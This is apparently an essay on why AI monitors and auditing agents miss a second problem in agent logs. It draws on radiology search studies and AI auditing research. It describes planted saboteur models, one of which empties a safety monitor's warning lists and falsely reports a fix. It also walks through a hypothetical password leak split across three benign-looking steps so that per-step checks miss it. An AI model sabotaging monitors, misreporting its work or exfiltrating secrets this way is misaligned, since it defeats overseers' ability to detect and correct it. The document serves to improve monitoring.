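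Fixation looks more like priming than like early stopping, since the agent keeps working but on the wrong idea, and it may not have found anything yet. In one of Anthropic's published examples, the agent suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, tested the idea and confirmed it. An investigator should follow up hunches like this, but an agent that persists with a wrong one uses up the investigation. An early hypothesis could therefore have the same effect as a first finding, even if it is false. This experiment couldn't show whether a *correct* finding also has that effect, because the model had only one hidden goal to identify.

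AuditBench has the same limit on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and told the investigator agent to identify the planted behaviour. The agent had no second behaviour to miss, and its instructions asked for only one. The researchers kept prompting it to continue until it had written 25,000 tokens, so it couldn't stop early. It then made up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This design is sensible for comparing auditing tools, which is AuditBench's purpose. To measure whether agents miss a second behaviour after finding the first, someone would have to plant two behaviours in the same model and compare the results with models that have only one of them.

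One AuditBench result suggests that material gathered earlier can steer an investigation. In some runs, the agent could read summaries of 50 test conversations that another auditing agent had already held with the model. With the summaries, it identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it identified a planted attitude to animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. The summaries may have drawn its attention away from animal welfare. They came from a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage, so they often contained little about animals. The agent may also have spent less effort on its own questions.

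Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could uncover good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, sometimes it couldn't separate useful results from noise, and sometimes it had the evidence but didn't form a hypothesis from it. In the last case, the agent resembles the monitor that reads the password line but doesn't recognise a leak.

### Sabotage that disappeared from the summary

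Anthropic's breadth-first red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, is less prone to fixation because what it finds in one conversation can't influence another already under way. In tests, it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Each test model had only one, so the three failures weren't cases of missing a second problem after finding a first.

When an audit covers hundreds of conversations, the difficulty shifts to combining the results. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) shows how findings can disappear at that stage. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models for comparison. An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. It summarised each one and scored it for various kinds of bad behaviour, then combined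 the results into an overall report and average scores for each model.

The reviews of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. In one transcript, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs, leaving it unable to detect anything, and then said it was fixed. But the overall reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained on the most blatant sabotage. Clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to cause harm, did not appear in the overall summary.

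The auditing agent went through the transcripts and wrote down the right finding for each act of sabotage, but it lost those findings in aggregation, when it reduced thousands of transcripts to one report. Examining more transcripts would have helped if the agent had stopped early and left some unexamined. Here, more transcripts of the same kind would have given it even more material to condense, and so more findings to omit.

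Averages hide rare findings because the many ordinary transcripts outweigh them. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 transcripts show obvious sabotage and score 9 out of 10 for misbehaviour, while the others average 2. The sabotage raises the overall average only from 2.00 to 2.07. A benign model that is slightly more careless overall would get a worse score than the model that committed sabotage.

All five models in the audit misbehaved erratically, including the benign ones, and Treutlein and colleagues think these many lesser problems may have hidden the sabotage. They also point out that all three saboteurs would have stood out against the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less. In that sense the audit had a second-problem effect, with minor findings crowding out a serious one. The crowding out happened in the summary, though, and nobody tested the same saboteurs without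 their other faults.

A human auditor recovered the lost evidence by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores. Within two hours, the auditor correctly identified all five models and put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%. The auditor still missed some things, including that one saboteur would state its plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors if prompted in an unusual format. Missing this didn't change the verdict, but it would have left a list of the model's faults incomplete.

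### Logs with several problems

Most published tests of monitors that read agents' logs can't show whether a monitor missed a second problem. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests only whether a monitor can tell if a log contains misbehaviour. A monitor that notices the disabled test and answers yes gets full marks, even if it missed the password. The researchers chose a yes-or-no question because reliable labels for anything more detailed are hard to obtain, and they say that real monitoring needn't be so simple.

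Other studies label only one point where a run went wrong. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) marks the first critical error that the agent doesn't correct and that is linked to the task's failure. The monitor is trained to tell the steps before this error from those after it, so that it can halt a failing run. A second error doesn't change the labels. They suit a monitor meant to halt the run early, but they don't train it to list everything that happened.

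*AgentRx* (2026) checks every step of a log against a set of rules and records each violation with its evidence. A judging model then picks the first step whose violations are enough to explain why the run failed. If one of the rules forbids sending passwords outside the company, the leak will be in the record. But the leak didn't stop the agent from doing its task, so it doesn't explain the failure and the verdict needn't include it. Anyone using a tool like this for security would need to read the list of violations as well as the verdict.

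In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) did ask models to report every problem. Four annotators with experience in software engineering marked 841 errors in 148 logs, an average of 5.68 per log. The errors range from trivial formatting mistakes to serious failures. In one case, an agent says it will pass a task to a search agent, but its code only prints the task. A model had to name the type of each error and the step where it occurred. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 11% accuracy on type and step together.

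That score is from early 2025, and much of the difficulty was unrelated to finding second problems. Some logs were too long for the models to take in at once, and a model that noticed an error but assigned it to the wrong type or step got no credit. The errors also arose naturally, so TRAIL has no version of a log with one error removed. Researchers could still make matched cases from its logs by repairing one error at a time, then check whether monitors found more of the others.

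## Do instructions and checklists help?

The easiest remedy for missed problems is a better instruction. Whoever runs the monitor can ask it to report every problem or give it a checklist. Either might raise recall in general, reduce the drop in recall after a first finding, or do both. Suppose a monitor's recall for a password leak falls from 60% to 45% when the log also contains a disabled test. A checklist that raised those figures to 80% and 65% would be well worth using, but the drop would still be 15 points. One that changed them to 61% and 60% would nearly eliminate the drop, but the monitor would still miss about 40% of password leaks.

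### Talking aloud and checklists in radiology

The case for a checklist came from the 2000 experiment in which Berbaum and colleagues had radiologists talk through their search. An added nodule no longer reduced the area under the ROC curve for the other abnormalities, but a smaller effect appeared when the researchers looked at abnormalities that a reader caught in one version of a film and missed in the other. The researchers suspected that readers had worked through an informal checklist to keep talking, and that this had protected them from the effect.

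Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, therefore gave 20 other radiologists a written checklist. It followed the order in which radiologists in the earlier experiment had most often searched, starting with an overall impression of the film and then the lungs. Each radiologist read 57 of the same films twice, once with the simulated nodule and once without.

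The nodule caused no measurable loss, but the radiologists did poorly overall. Their average area under the curve was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for those who had talked aloud, and the researchers concluded that the results didn't justify recommending a checklist. The comparison had no unaided group, so it doesn't show that reading with a checklist is worse than reading without one. Radiologists who already miss many abnormalities have fewer detections to lose when a nodule is present, so the absence of a loss is weak evidence that the checklist prevented one.

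AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, a radiology news site's report on the trial, quotes the researchers as concluding that a checklist fails to prevent the effect. This conclusion doesn't fit well with the trial's results, which showed no effect on average. Differences between readers may partly explain the mismatch. The half who were willing to consider using a checklist in practice were less accurate than the rest (0.64 against 0.71) and lost more accuracy when the nodule was present. Eighteen of the 20 readers found the checklist tedious and time-consuming.

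Readers also had to turn away from the image to consult the written list. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, removed that difficulty by having 20 radiologists go through a checklist aloud while they read 64 digital chest images. Adding a nodule still made them substantially more reluctant to report other abnormalities, just as it had in the 2015 experiment without a checklist. The researchers concluded that a spoken checklist may help students organise a search but doesn't prevent the effect. (The 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues states that the two checklists "did affect" the error rate, but the sentence seems to have lost a "not".)

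The 2016 result makes sense if the nodule mainly raises the radiologist's threshold for reporting other abnormalities. A checklist directs attention to each part of the chest in turn, but it helps much less when the radiologist looks at the right place and decides the evidence isn't strong enough.

### Aids that point at part of the image

Software that marks suspicious areas might free a radiologist to look elsewhere. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) tested an idealised version, with simulated prompts that marked every added nodule and nothing else. The 16 readers reported more nodules than readers in the original experiment. But their accuracy for the other abnormalities still fell when the nodule was present, from 0.68 to 0.65. This drop did not differ significantly from earlier ones. Readers also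 seemed to set a stricter threshold for reporting (p = 0.052), which the researchers thought might mean they searched less for other abnormalities.

These perfect prompts made sure that the reader found the nodule, but the other abnormalities were the ones at risk of being missed. A script that flags every disabled test before the monitor starts would have the same limitation. It would make sure that the monitor caught the disabled test, which it was already likely to catch, but wouldn't help it find the password.

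In Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues (2013), *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest*, the prompts pointed to the targets that readers were missing. Fifteen radiologists in training read 51 chest CT scans, 24 of which contained subtle nodules. This time the researchers added other abnormalities and measured accuracy for the nodules. Prompts made the readers much more accurate at finding nodules without making them worse at finding the other abnormalities. The study found no second-miss effect for the prompts to remove, possibly because readers found so few nodules even on scans without the added abnormalities.

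The same readers also became substantially better at finding nodules when they read a set of scans with nothing else added. Schartz and colleagues call this a focused nodule-detection task and conclude that what radiologists detect in CT depends heavily on the task. Narrowing a search can therefore help readers find what they are still looking for.

Drawing attention to one area can make people search the rest less thoroughly. A contrast material makes some organs stand out on an X-ray, and radiologists report fewer abnormalities elsewhere in the abdomen when they read contrast images than when they read plain ones. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1996), in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, tracked the gaze of ten radiologists on the cases that had shown the largest differences in an earlier experiment. The radiologists spent significantly less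 time looking at the regions without contrast than at the same regions of plain films. They had looked at most of the abnormalities they missed on plain films, but most of their misses on contrast images happened because they hadn't scanned the area properly.

This is one of the few radiology results in which readers did neglect part of the image, and they did so because the contrast material drew their attention elsewhere, not because they had already found something. A log viewer that highlights failed tests in red might similarly lead a human reviewer to neglect the rest of the log, and a prompt that dwells on test tampering might lead an agent to neglect other relevant files when choosing which to open.

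### Where checklists do better

Checklists have a better record when each display holds only one target. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) describes a task modelled on a radiologist who is looking for cancer but should also report pneumonia. Volunteers memorised six targets, three of them specific pictures and three broad categories such as animals or cars. Adamo and colleagues say a checklist can help in single-target searches like this one, but suggest that the possibility of several targets may change how well it works.

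*Development and validation of a checklist* reports a similar benefit in a task closer to auditing a log. Eight physicists checked radiotherapy plans containing known errors. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without a checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with one. All of them worked without the checklist first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In a follow-up with separate groups of trainees, those without a revised checklist caught 53% of the errors and those with it caught 70%, but with only 14 people the difference was not statistically significant. The trainees' flawed plans averaged one error each, so the follow-up mostly tested how well people find errors in general and gave them little chance to miss a second error in the same plan.

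An instruction can also change how long people search without telling them what to look for. In *Great expectations*, two groups of students received instructions that differed by one sentence. One group was told, correctly, that each display could have one or two targets. The other was told that a display could have up to two, which wrongly implied that some had none. Neither group was told whether its answers were right.

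The students who thought a display might be empty gave up sooner, found fewer single targets and raised fewer false alarms. The difference lasted for the whole experiment, although both groups saw the same mixture of displays. The researchers describe a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people who expect few targets stop early, find few, and conclude that they were right. (They tested the groups one after the other instead of assigning students at random, so some of the difference could have come from the students themselves.)

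The other group's extra persistence didn't carry over to second targets, presumably because finding one target satisfied the instruction. By analogy, telling a monitor that a log contains at least one problem might make it search a clean-looking log more persistently, but not make it more likely to find the password once it has found the disabled test.

### What a request for "all" problems can change

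The obvious instruction to give a monitor is to report all the problems in the log. Its clearest effect is to widen the scope of the question, so that a monitor that recognises a leak has no reason to leave it out as irrelevant. The instruction may also make the monitor somewhat less likely to stop searching after one finding, since a report with one item no longer obviously completes the task.

Telling a monitor to list all problems doesn't give it an ability it lacks. If it mistakes the outside request for routine usage statistics, it will leave the leak off the list. If the agent has used up its turns or context window, the instruction doesn't give it any more. The instruction also doesn't provide a way to check whether the list is complete. This may be why, in *Beyond Single Bugs*, models told to identify every flaw still often named a smaller share as the number of flaws rose.

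"All" also leaves open what counts as a problem, so one monitor may count only serious breaches while another counts every untidy line. A quota, such as five problems, would be more definite but would encourage the monitor to pad the list. Telling the monitor that it has certainly missed something would also encourage padding, and would often be false.

### A lung nodule and an unmentioned emergency

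*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) shows most clearly how much scope matters. The title refers to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in one task fail to notice something conspicuous. In the best-known medical example, 83% of radiologists searching a CT scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into it.

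Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and an emergency such as a tension pneumothorax (air trapped in the chest under pressure). Four models received every case with three different instructions. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the focused one was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one was to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Two separate language model calls judged whether each response reported the emergency.

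All four models reported the emergency in about 100% of cases under the open instruction. Under the focused instruction, which asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None reported it under the strict instruction, but there they were simply obeying. The focused instruction didn't forbid anything, and a doctor might make such an ordinary request without meaning to exclude an emergency.

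Shin also varied the number of questions about the nodule. A single question brought reports of the emergency close to zero, and answers averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open request. With three questions, answers grew to about 1,050 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 again mentioned the emergency in 88% of cases. The OpenAI models stayed at zero however long their answers were. Shin concludes that the breadth of what a model sets out to report matters more than the number of questions.

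This result isn't evidence of satisfaction of search with the nodule as the first finding. Every case contained the nodule and only the instruction changed, but measuring the effect of a first finding would have required matched cases without the nodule. The focused prompt also named the nodule, so the model didn't have to find it.

The open condition is mild evidence against a strong second-miss effect, because the models reported the emergency almost every time even though the nodule was still in the text. But recall was close to 100%, so the cases were too easy to reveal the kind of modest loss that might appear in a long log.

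Some of the omissions may also be an artefact of the judging, because the judges saw only the first 1,500 characters of each response. When Shin repeated the focused request three weeks later and had the judges read whole responses, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 20% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 19%, more than double the original rates, although the models may have changed between the two runs. In the repeat, the models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so a reader who checked only whether the response answered the question would usually have been satisfied.

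Shin is the only author and relied on language models for the judging, apart from spot checks. Shin built the 64 cases from eight descriptions of nodules and eight emergencies, so they are far from 64 independent tests. Allowing for the shared templates widens the 95% interval for GPT-4o's 8% from 2–14% to 0–23%, still far below 100%.

The result also depends heavily on the model. On 24 of the cases, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the emergency 83% to 96% of the time under the focused and strict instructions. It still did so 96% of the time when the prompt warned that mentioning any other finding would count as failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro never exceeded 9%. GPT-5 never reported the emergency in a usable response, but only nine usable pairs remained for the focused instruction because it often ran out of tokens before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were not their developers' newest models when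 Shin tested them in June 2026. Someone choosing a monitor can't assume that it will report a leak when asked only about tests, but can easily check by giving it the same logs with a narrow prompt and an open one.

### Three forms of prompt

Developers can prompt a monitor for a complete report in several ways. One is an *open request*, such as "Report everything the agent did in this log that it should not have done." This doesn't restrict which problems the monitor can report, so it suits problems that nobody anticipated. But it leaves the monitor to decide which kinds of problem to consider. If the report doesn't mention leaks, the reader can't tell whether the monitor checked for them.

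A *list of categories* in a single call names what to look for, such as disabled tests, secrets sent outside the company, deleted files, changed permissions and false claims of success. The list makes clear that a leaked password is within scope, and it may remind the monitor of a category it would not have considered. Shin's results suggest that this matters a great deal for models that keep strictly to their task. But the monitor can still report only the disabled test, which leaves it unclear whether it checked the other four categories. *Beyond Single Bugs* listed 25 types of flaw in this way, so a list does not guarantee that a model will check every category.

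A *required verdict for each category* removes that ambiguity. The monitor has to write "found", "not found" or "not checked" beside every category and give its evidence. This is an enumeration protocol, a fixed procedure in which the reviewer lists what must be checked, or everything it found, before concluding. For secrets, the evidence might be a list of every request the agent sent to an outside server, with destinations and contents. The monitor would then have to list the request that carried the password before giving a verdict on it.

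This form is the most likely to recover a problem that the monitor recognised but didn't volunteer. It asks directly about leaks, and in Hou and Tang's logic puzzles, when the prompt pointed towards a solution that a model seldom offered, the model could usually find it. The form also requires a broad answer, so one finding can't make up the whole report. A monitor with a raised threshold would at least have to answer "not found", and the tester could count how often that answer is wrong.

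When all the categories share one call, earlier verdicts could still influence later ones, because "disabled test: found" is already in the text by the time the monitor reaches the secrets category. Changing the order of the categories between runs would show whether this happens, and giving each category its own call would prevent it.

### Problems outside the list and boxes ticked without looking

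A list makes a monitor search more broadly if its task was narrow, but less broadly if it was asked to look for any problem. Suppose the coding agent also copied code whose licence forbids commercial use. None of the five categories covers that, and a monitor that treats the list as its whole job will miss it, much as the models missed the pneumothorax. Adding "anything else" as a final category is sensible, but the earlier categories can still influence what the monitor looks for. A separate run with an open request and no list avoids that influence. The person who wrote the list can also plant a few problems that it doesn't cover and see how many the monitor reports.

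The opposite danger is that a monitor fills in the checklist without doing the checks. Unlike 18 of the 20 radiologists, a model doesn't find a checklist tedious, but it can still write "not found" beside secrets after reading only ten of ten thousand lines. If anything, the completed form makes the omission worse, because a reader who would have wondered about a missing category now sees a clear answer.

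Evidence helps only if somebody can check it. "I reviewed the network activity and found nothing unusual" is worthless as evidence. A list of outside requests is much better, because a simple script can compare it with the requests in the log. For an agent that opens files itself, the record of its commands allows a similar check, like the one Smyth and colleagues used. A monitor that can't support "not found" should not be penalized for answering "not checked", or it will learn to avoid that answer.

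### More explanation, more false alarms

Some ways of asking a monitor for evidence make its judgments worse. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to judge whether each program met the written requirement without running the code. One prompt asked only for yes or no. Another also asked for a short explanation, and the fullest prompt asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

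The table shows how often each model wrongly rejected a correct program on HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks in the study.

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 36% | 31% | 49% |

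Every model rejected more correct programs with the fullest prompt than with the plain question. Asking only for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much harsher and Claude somewhat harsher, but it made Gemini and Mistral slightly more lenient.

Some of the extra rejections were of buggy programs, but far more were of correct ones. With the plain question, GPT-4o accepted 4 of HumanEval's 164 buggy programs and rejected 43 of the correct ones. With the fullest prompt, it accepted no buggy programs and rejected 120 correct ones, so it caught four more bugs but raised 77 more false alarms. That might be acceptable if a missed bug could empty a bank account and a person had time to check everything, but in most audits the four bugs would be hard to find among the false alarms.

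With the fullest prompt, the model gives its verdict first, so the explanation that follows can't have informed it. The prompt itself presumably changed the verdict, since the model had read all of it before answering. Two of the prompt's three steps, the explanation and the fix, apply only if the answer is no, which may suggest to the model that there is a fault. Jin and Chen didn't test this possibility separately, but a cautious prompt for an AI monitor would require evidence before the verdict, whether that verdict is "found" or "not found", and leave the repair to a later step.

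Jin and Chen classified 4,190 cases in which models rejected correct programs. In 48% of them, the model broadly claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without a testable example. In another 14%, it invented a requirement that wasn't in the task. A monitor should therefore have to cite the rule that the agent broke and the line that broke it. For a bug in code, it should supply an input that makes the program fail. Jin and Chen propose a similar check, which runs both the original program and the model's proposed fix against tests before accepting the rejection.

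In their study, models gave one verdict on a short program with at most one planted bug, and several of the models are old. The study doesn't measure how often models miss a second problem, or how they handle checklists with many categories. But each category added to a checklist is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly answers "found" 5% of the time in each of 25 categories, and the errors are independent, 72% of clean logs will produce at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁵). Cutting the list to the ten most important categories would reduce that to 40%.

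Open requests can help models find hidden problems, but they can also cause false alarms. In another of Shin's experiments, models were told to describe everything in chest images, including anything unexpected or artificial. GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 4 of the 11 images (36%) that contained none. None of the models did so when the task was to count ribs.

Anyone comparing prompts should therefore run each one on all four versions of the logs. A large sample is needed to show that a prompt has reduced the loss caused by the disabled test, because this means comparing two differences, each with its own error. With 200 separate logs of each kind, the margin of error on a single loss was about 8.4 points. The margin on the change in that loss between two prompts would be about 12 points (8.4 × √2), so a checklist that completely removed a 10-point loss could easily appear to have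 had no effect. Using the same logs for both prompts would narrow that margin.

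## Dividing the material and setting aside what has been found

A monitor with a checklist in its prompt still decides for itself how thoroughly to check each item. Forced coverage takes that decision away from it. A program outside the monitor decides which parts of the material the monitor examines and when the review is finished. For the payments log, the procedure could look like this:

1. The program splits the log into units, such as single steps, and saves the full list of units before the review begins.
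2. It sends each unit to the model in a fresh call that contains the instructions and the unit, but no earlier findings.
3. It records a verdict for every unit and repeats any call that fails or gives no clear verdict. This part of the review ends when the list has no blanks.
4. A separate pass looks for problems that involve more than one unit.

Under this procedure, the monitor can't stop after the disabled test because it doesn't decide when to stop. The disabled test also can't affect how it reads the password line, because the call with that line doesn't mention the test. But forced coverage only guarantees that the model receives every part. In the Antaeus experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 missed most of the vulnerabilities even when it checked every listed function.

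### Flaws near the end of a file

Splitting the log might also help a monitor that would otherwise receive it all at once, if models read the end of a long text less well than the beginning. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, tested whether they do on 794 files, each with one known flaw. The flaws were cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser), SQL injection (which lets an attacker send commands to a database) and path traversal (which gives access to files outside the permitted folder). Six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, were told the type of flaw and had to name a line that contained it.

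The models found fewer flaws in longer files and fewer flaws that came late in a file. Because length and position are correlated in real code, the researchers also took five flaws of each type and placed each one at different positions in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters. Position mattered more than length. In the longest files, the models mostly found flaws near the beginning, and their wrong answers clustered there too. The researchers call this "lost in the end". They suggest that the models may have learned to look near the beginning because most known flaws in real files occur in the first 10,000 characters.

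Each file had only one flaw to find, so this isn't a second-miss effect, but it could easily be mistaken for one. A monitor that reads the ends of logs badly will tend to report a disabled test at step 5 and miss a password leak at step 35, whether or not finding the first affected its search for the second.

The researchers then split the files into pieces of at most 6,500, 3,000, 1,500 or 500 characters and gave each piece to the model separately. The table shows recall for two of the models with whichever piece size worked best.

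| Flaw | GPT-3.5, whole file | GPT-3.5, split | GPT-4o, whole file | GPT-4o, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 19% | 38% | 31% | 41% |
| SQL injection | 47% | 64% | 51% | 65% |
| Path traversal | 40% | 53% | 57% | 67% |

The claim that splitting raises recall by up to 95% comes from GPT-3.5's results on cross-site scripting. That is a relative increase, from 19% to 38%, and the model still missed most of the flaws. The average relative gain across all models and flaw types was 37%.

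Even these gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of four piece sizes after seeing the results, and because a lucky guess is much more likely in a 500-character piece, which may contain only a dozen lines, than in a whole file. False alarms also rose, mostly because the models lacked context. For example, every model flagged a database query that included text typed by a user, because the code that made the text safe was in another piece.

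Newer results are mixed. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found that a flaw's position within a single function had no significant effect, and that models did better on longer functions. This is compatible with the effect Sovrano and colleagues saw, because a function is usually much shorter than the files they used. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) varied how much code from other functions the model received. Only three of its 12 comparisons were significant, and in all three the model did better with less context.

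Extra code can also lead a model to examine the wrong part of a program. In *Representation Matters* (2026), models did worse when given a diagram of a program's structure and its source code than when given the diagram alone. Some of the longer prompts didn't fit and had to be cut. But in one case where everything fitted, the model examined a calculation in an unrelated routine and missed the flawed one.

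Anyone with a current monitor can test it for the position effect by planting the same leak at step 5, 20 or 35 of otherwise identical logs. If recall is the same at all three positions, a leak's late position is no reason to split the log, though early stopping and priming might still be reasons to.

### What is lost between the pieces

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates the losses from splitting the material into three factors. The first is the share of the achievable score that would survive the split if every later step were perfect. The second is the share that survives merging the results, and the third is the share that survives the model's mistakes on individual pieces. The overall share is the product of the three. If splitting preserves 90%, merging 95% and the individual readings 90%, the system keeps 77% of the achievable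 score (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9).

A single reading avoids the losses from splitting and merging, but its errors grow with the length of the text. If they grow faster than in proportion to length, and the loss per piece stays below some fixed limit, it follows that splitting must do better beyond a certain length. In the experiments, on tasks such as retrieving a value from a long list and answering questions about long documents, weaker models working on pieces often beat GPT-4o reading everything at once. When the answer depended heavily on connections between pieces, using a better model to read the pieces couldn't make up for the loss from splitting.

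Security work often depends on such connections. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of faults in security research with language models, warns that even a complete function may not contain enough information to reveal its flaw. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), eight models used excerpts of the evidence to answer questions about 17 simulated incidents. Their recall was between 35% and 46% with one excerpt and between 64% and 94% with seven. A larger set of excerpts is more likely to include the right one, but the models also differed in how well they combined them. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 39% to 94%, while GPT-4 went from 46% to 67%. Using 14 excerpts brought no further benefit.

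### Forty steps and five categories

Suppose the payments log has 40 steps of 500 tokens each, the instructions are 1,000 tokens long, and the reviewer wants a verdict on each of the five checklist categories, from disabled tests to false claims of success. Checking every step for every category separately takes 200 calls. The main options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Calls | Tokens the model reads |
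|---|---|---|
| Whole log, all categories at once | 1 | 21,000 |
| Whole log, one category per call | 5 | 105,000 |
| One step per call, all categories | 40 | 60,000 |
| One step and one category per call | 200 | 300,000 |
| One step and one category per call, with the whole log attached | 200 | 4,200,000 |

The 200 separate checks cost about 14 times as much as one reading. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, they cost $1.50 instead of 11 cents. The difference is trivial for one important log but considerable for a company with a million logs a month. Attaching the whole log to every call for context would raise the price to $21.

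More checks also produce more false alarms, as with a long checklist. If each of 200 checks wrongly reports a problem 1% of the time, a clean log will produce two false alarms on average, which a person or a second model then has to filter out.

The 200 checks will catch the password leak if the agent sends the password in plain text in a single step. Now suppose the agent reads the password from a settings file at step 6, copies it into a variable called "build_tag" at step 19, and sends "build_tag" to an outside server at step 33. Step 6 is normal, because the program needs the password to connect to its database. Step 19 looks like housekeeping, and step 33 looks like sending usage statistics. All 200 checks can reasonably return "not found" based on the evidence in each call, even though the log contains a leak. A single reading of the whole log might have connected the three steps.

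Checking combinations of steps isn't practical. Forty steps make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and this leak needs three steps. It is better to have each call record facts along with its verdict, such as which secrets the step read, which values it copied and what it sent out. At 50 tokens per step, the records come to 2,000 tokens, and a model can follow the password through them in one call.

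The instructions have to ask for facts that aren't problems in themselves. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding the second-smallest number in a long list divided among several workers. Each worker has to return the two smallest numbers in its piece, not just the second-smallest, because the two smallest overall may be in the same piece or in different ones. Similarly, a call that returns only violations will discard step 6, and the final pass will have nothing to connect to step 33.

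The records contain only what someone thought to ask for, so a full reading with an open request is still worthwhile. Forty calls with five verdicts each, one pass over the records and one full reading use about 84,000 tokens in total, four times as many as the full reading alone. This is probably a better use of money than 200 isolated checks. One finding can still influence another within a step, but two problems in the same step should be fairly rare.

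The report format should also allow for a problem that has no single location. The audit prompt in *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, explicitly invites findings that span several files or have no responsible line. The agent enters zero for the line numbers and names all the files involved. If a form required one step number per finding, a monitor might omit the three-step leak or report only its last step.

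### Deciding in advance what is enough

A program can easily list the steps of a log, but some audits have no fixed list of items to check. An agent investigating a company's security practices, for example, could always read another document. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built at Salesforce that has the same problem when it prepares reports on potential customers.

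The system outlines everything the report must answer and checks the outline for gaps before it searches, because early results can bias the search towards whatever is easy to find. A planner turns the outline into research steps, and a separate agent carries out each step with only the earlier results it needs. Each agent starts by writing down what would count as sufficient evidence. To describe a customer's organisation, for instance, it might need the relevant teams, the key roles, who reports to whom and who makes the decisions. It then searches until it judges that it has met those conditions.

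Choubey and colleagues tested the system on ten customers, scoring each report from 1 to 5 on 124 questions. They then removed parts of the design.

| Version | Average coverage (1–5) | Public searches | Internal searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.31 | 327 | 90 |
| Steps in sequence, sharing all earlier results | 4.10 | 368 | 112 |
| Without sufficiency conditions | 4.02 | 224 | 64 |
| Without the check of the outline | 3.94 | 216 | 65 |
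| Without the outline | 3.80 | 198 | 57 |

Without sufficiency conditions, the agents made about 30% fewer searches and covered less. The number of searches can't fully explain coverage, since the sequential version searched more than the full system and still covered less. The sequential version's agents worked with everything that earlier steps had produced, which forced coverage avoids by using fresh calls.

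Choubey and colleagues say that, of the last three changes, removing the sufficiency conditions hurt performance the most. That fits the table only if the changes are cumulative, meaning the version without an outline also lacks the outline check and the conditions. The outline's separate contribution is therefore uncertain. The smaller differences are also uncertain, because there were ten customers and no margins of error.

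The weakness for an audit is that the agent both sets the conditions and decides whether it has met them. A monitor could decide that one confirmed violation is enough evidence about a log. The conditions should describe the search ("every outside request examined") rather than its result ("a leak confirmed"), and a program should verify them wherever it can.

### Taking the first finding away

A reviewer can also remove the first problem and search again. Cain and Mitroff (2013) tested this with volunteers in *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*. People found more of the remaining targets when a found target disappeared from the display, or when it stayed but changed to a conspicuous colour that made it easy to ignore. Replacing it with an ordinary distractor didn't help. Cain and Mitroff concluded that remembering the found target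 does more harm than seeing it. That explanation fits poorly with Gorbunova and colleagues' finding that loading people's memory didn't make them miss more second targets.

Removing the target that had been found didn't eliminate the loss on its own. In *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, Cain, Biggs and colleagues (2014) ended each search as soon as the volunteer clicked on a T, removed that T, and showed the display again half a second later. Volunteers found 60% of pale Ts that had been alone from the start, but only 50% of those left over after they had found a dark one. The difference disappeared when three to five other displays came in between, with figures of 61.2% and 61.4% across four experiments with 58 volunteers. Airport security officers showed no loss either, and knowing that displays would return made no difference.

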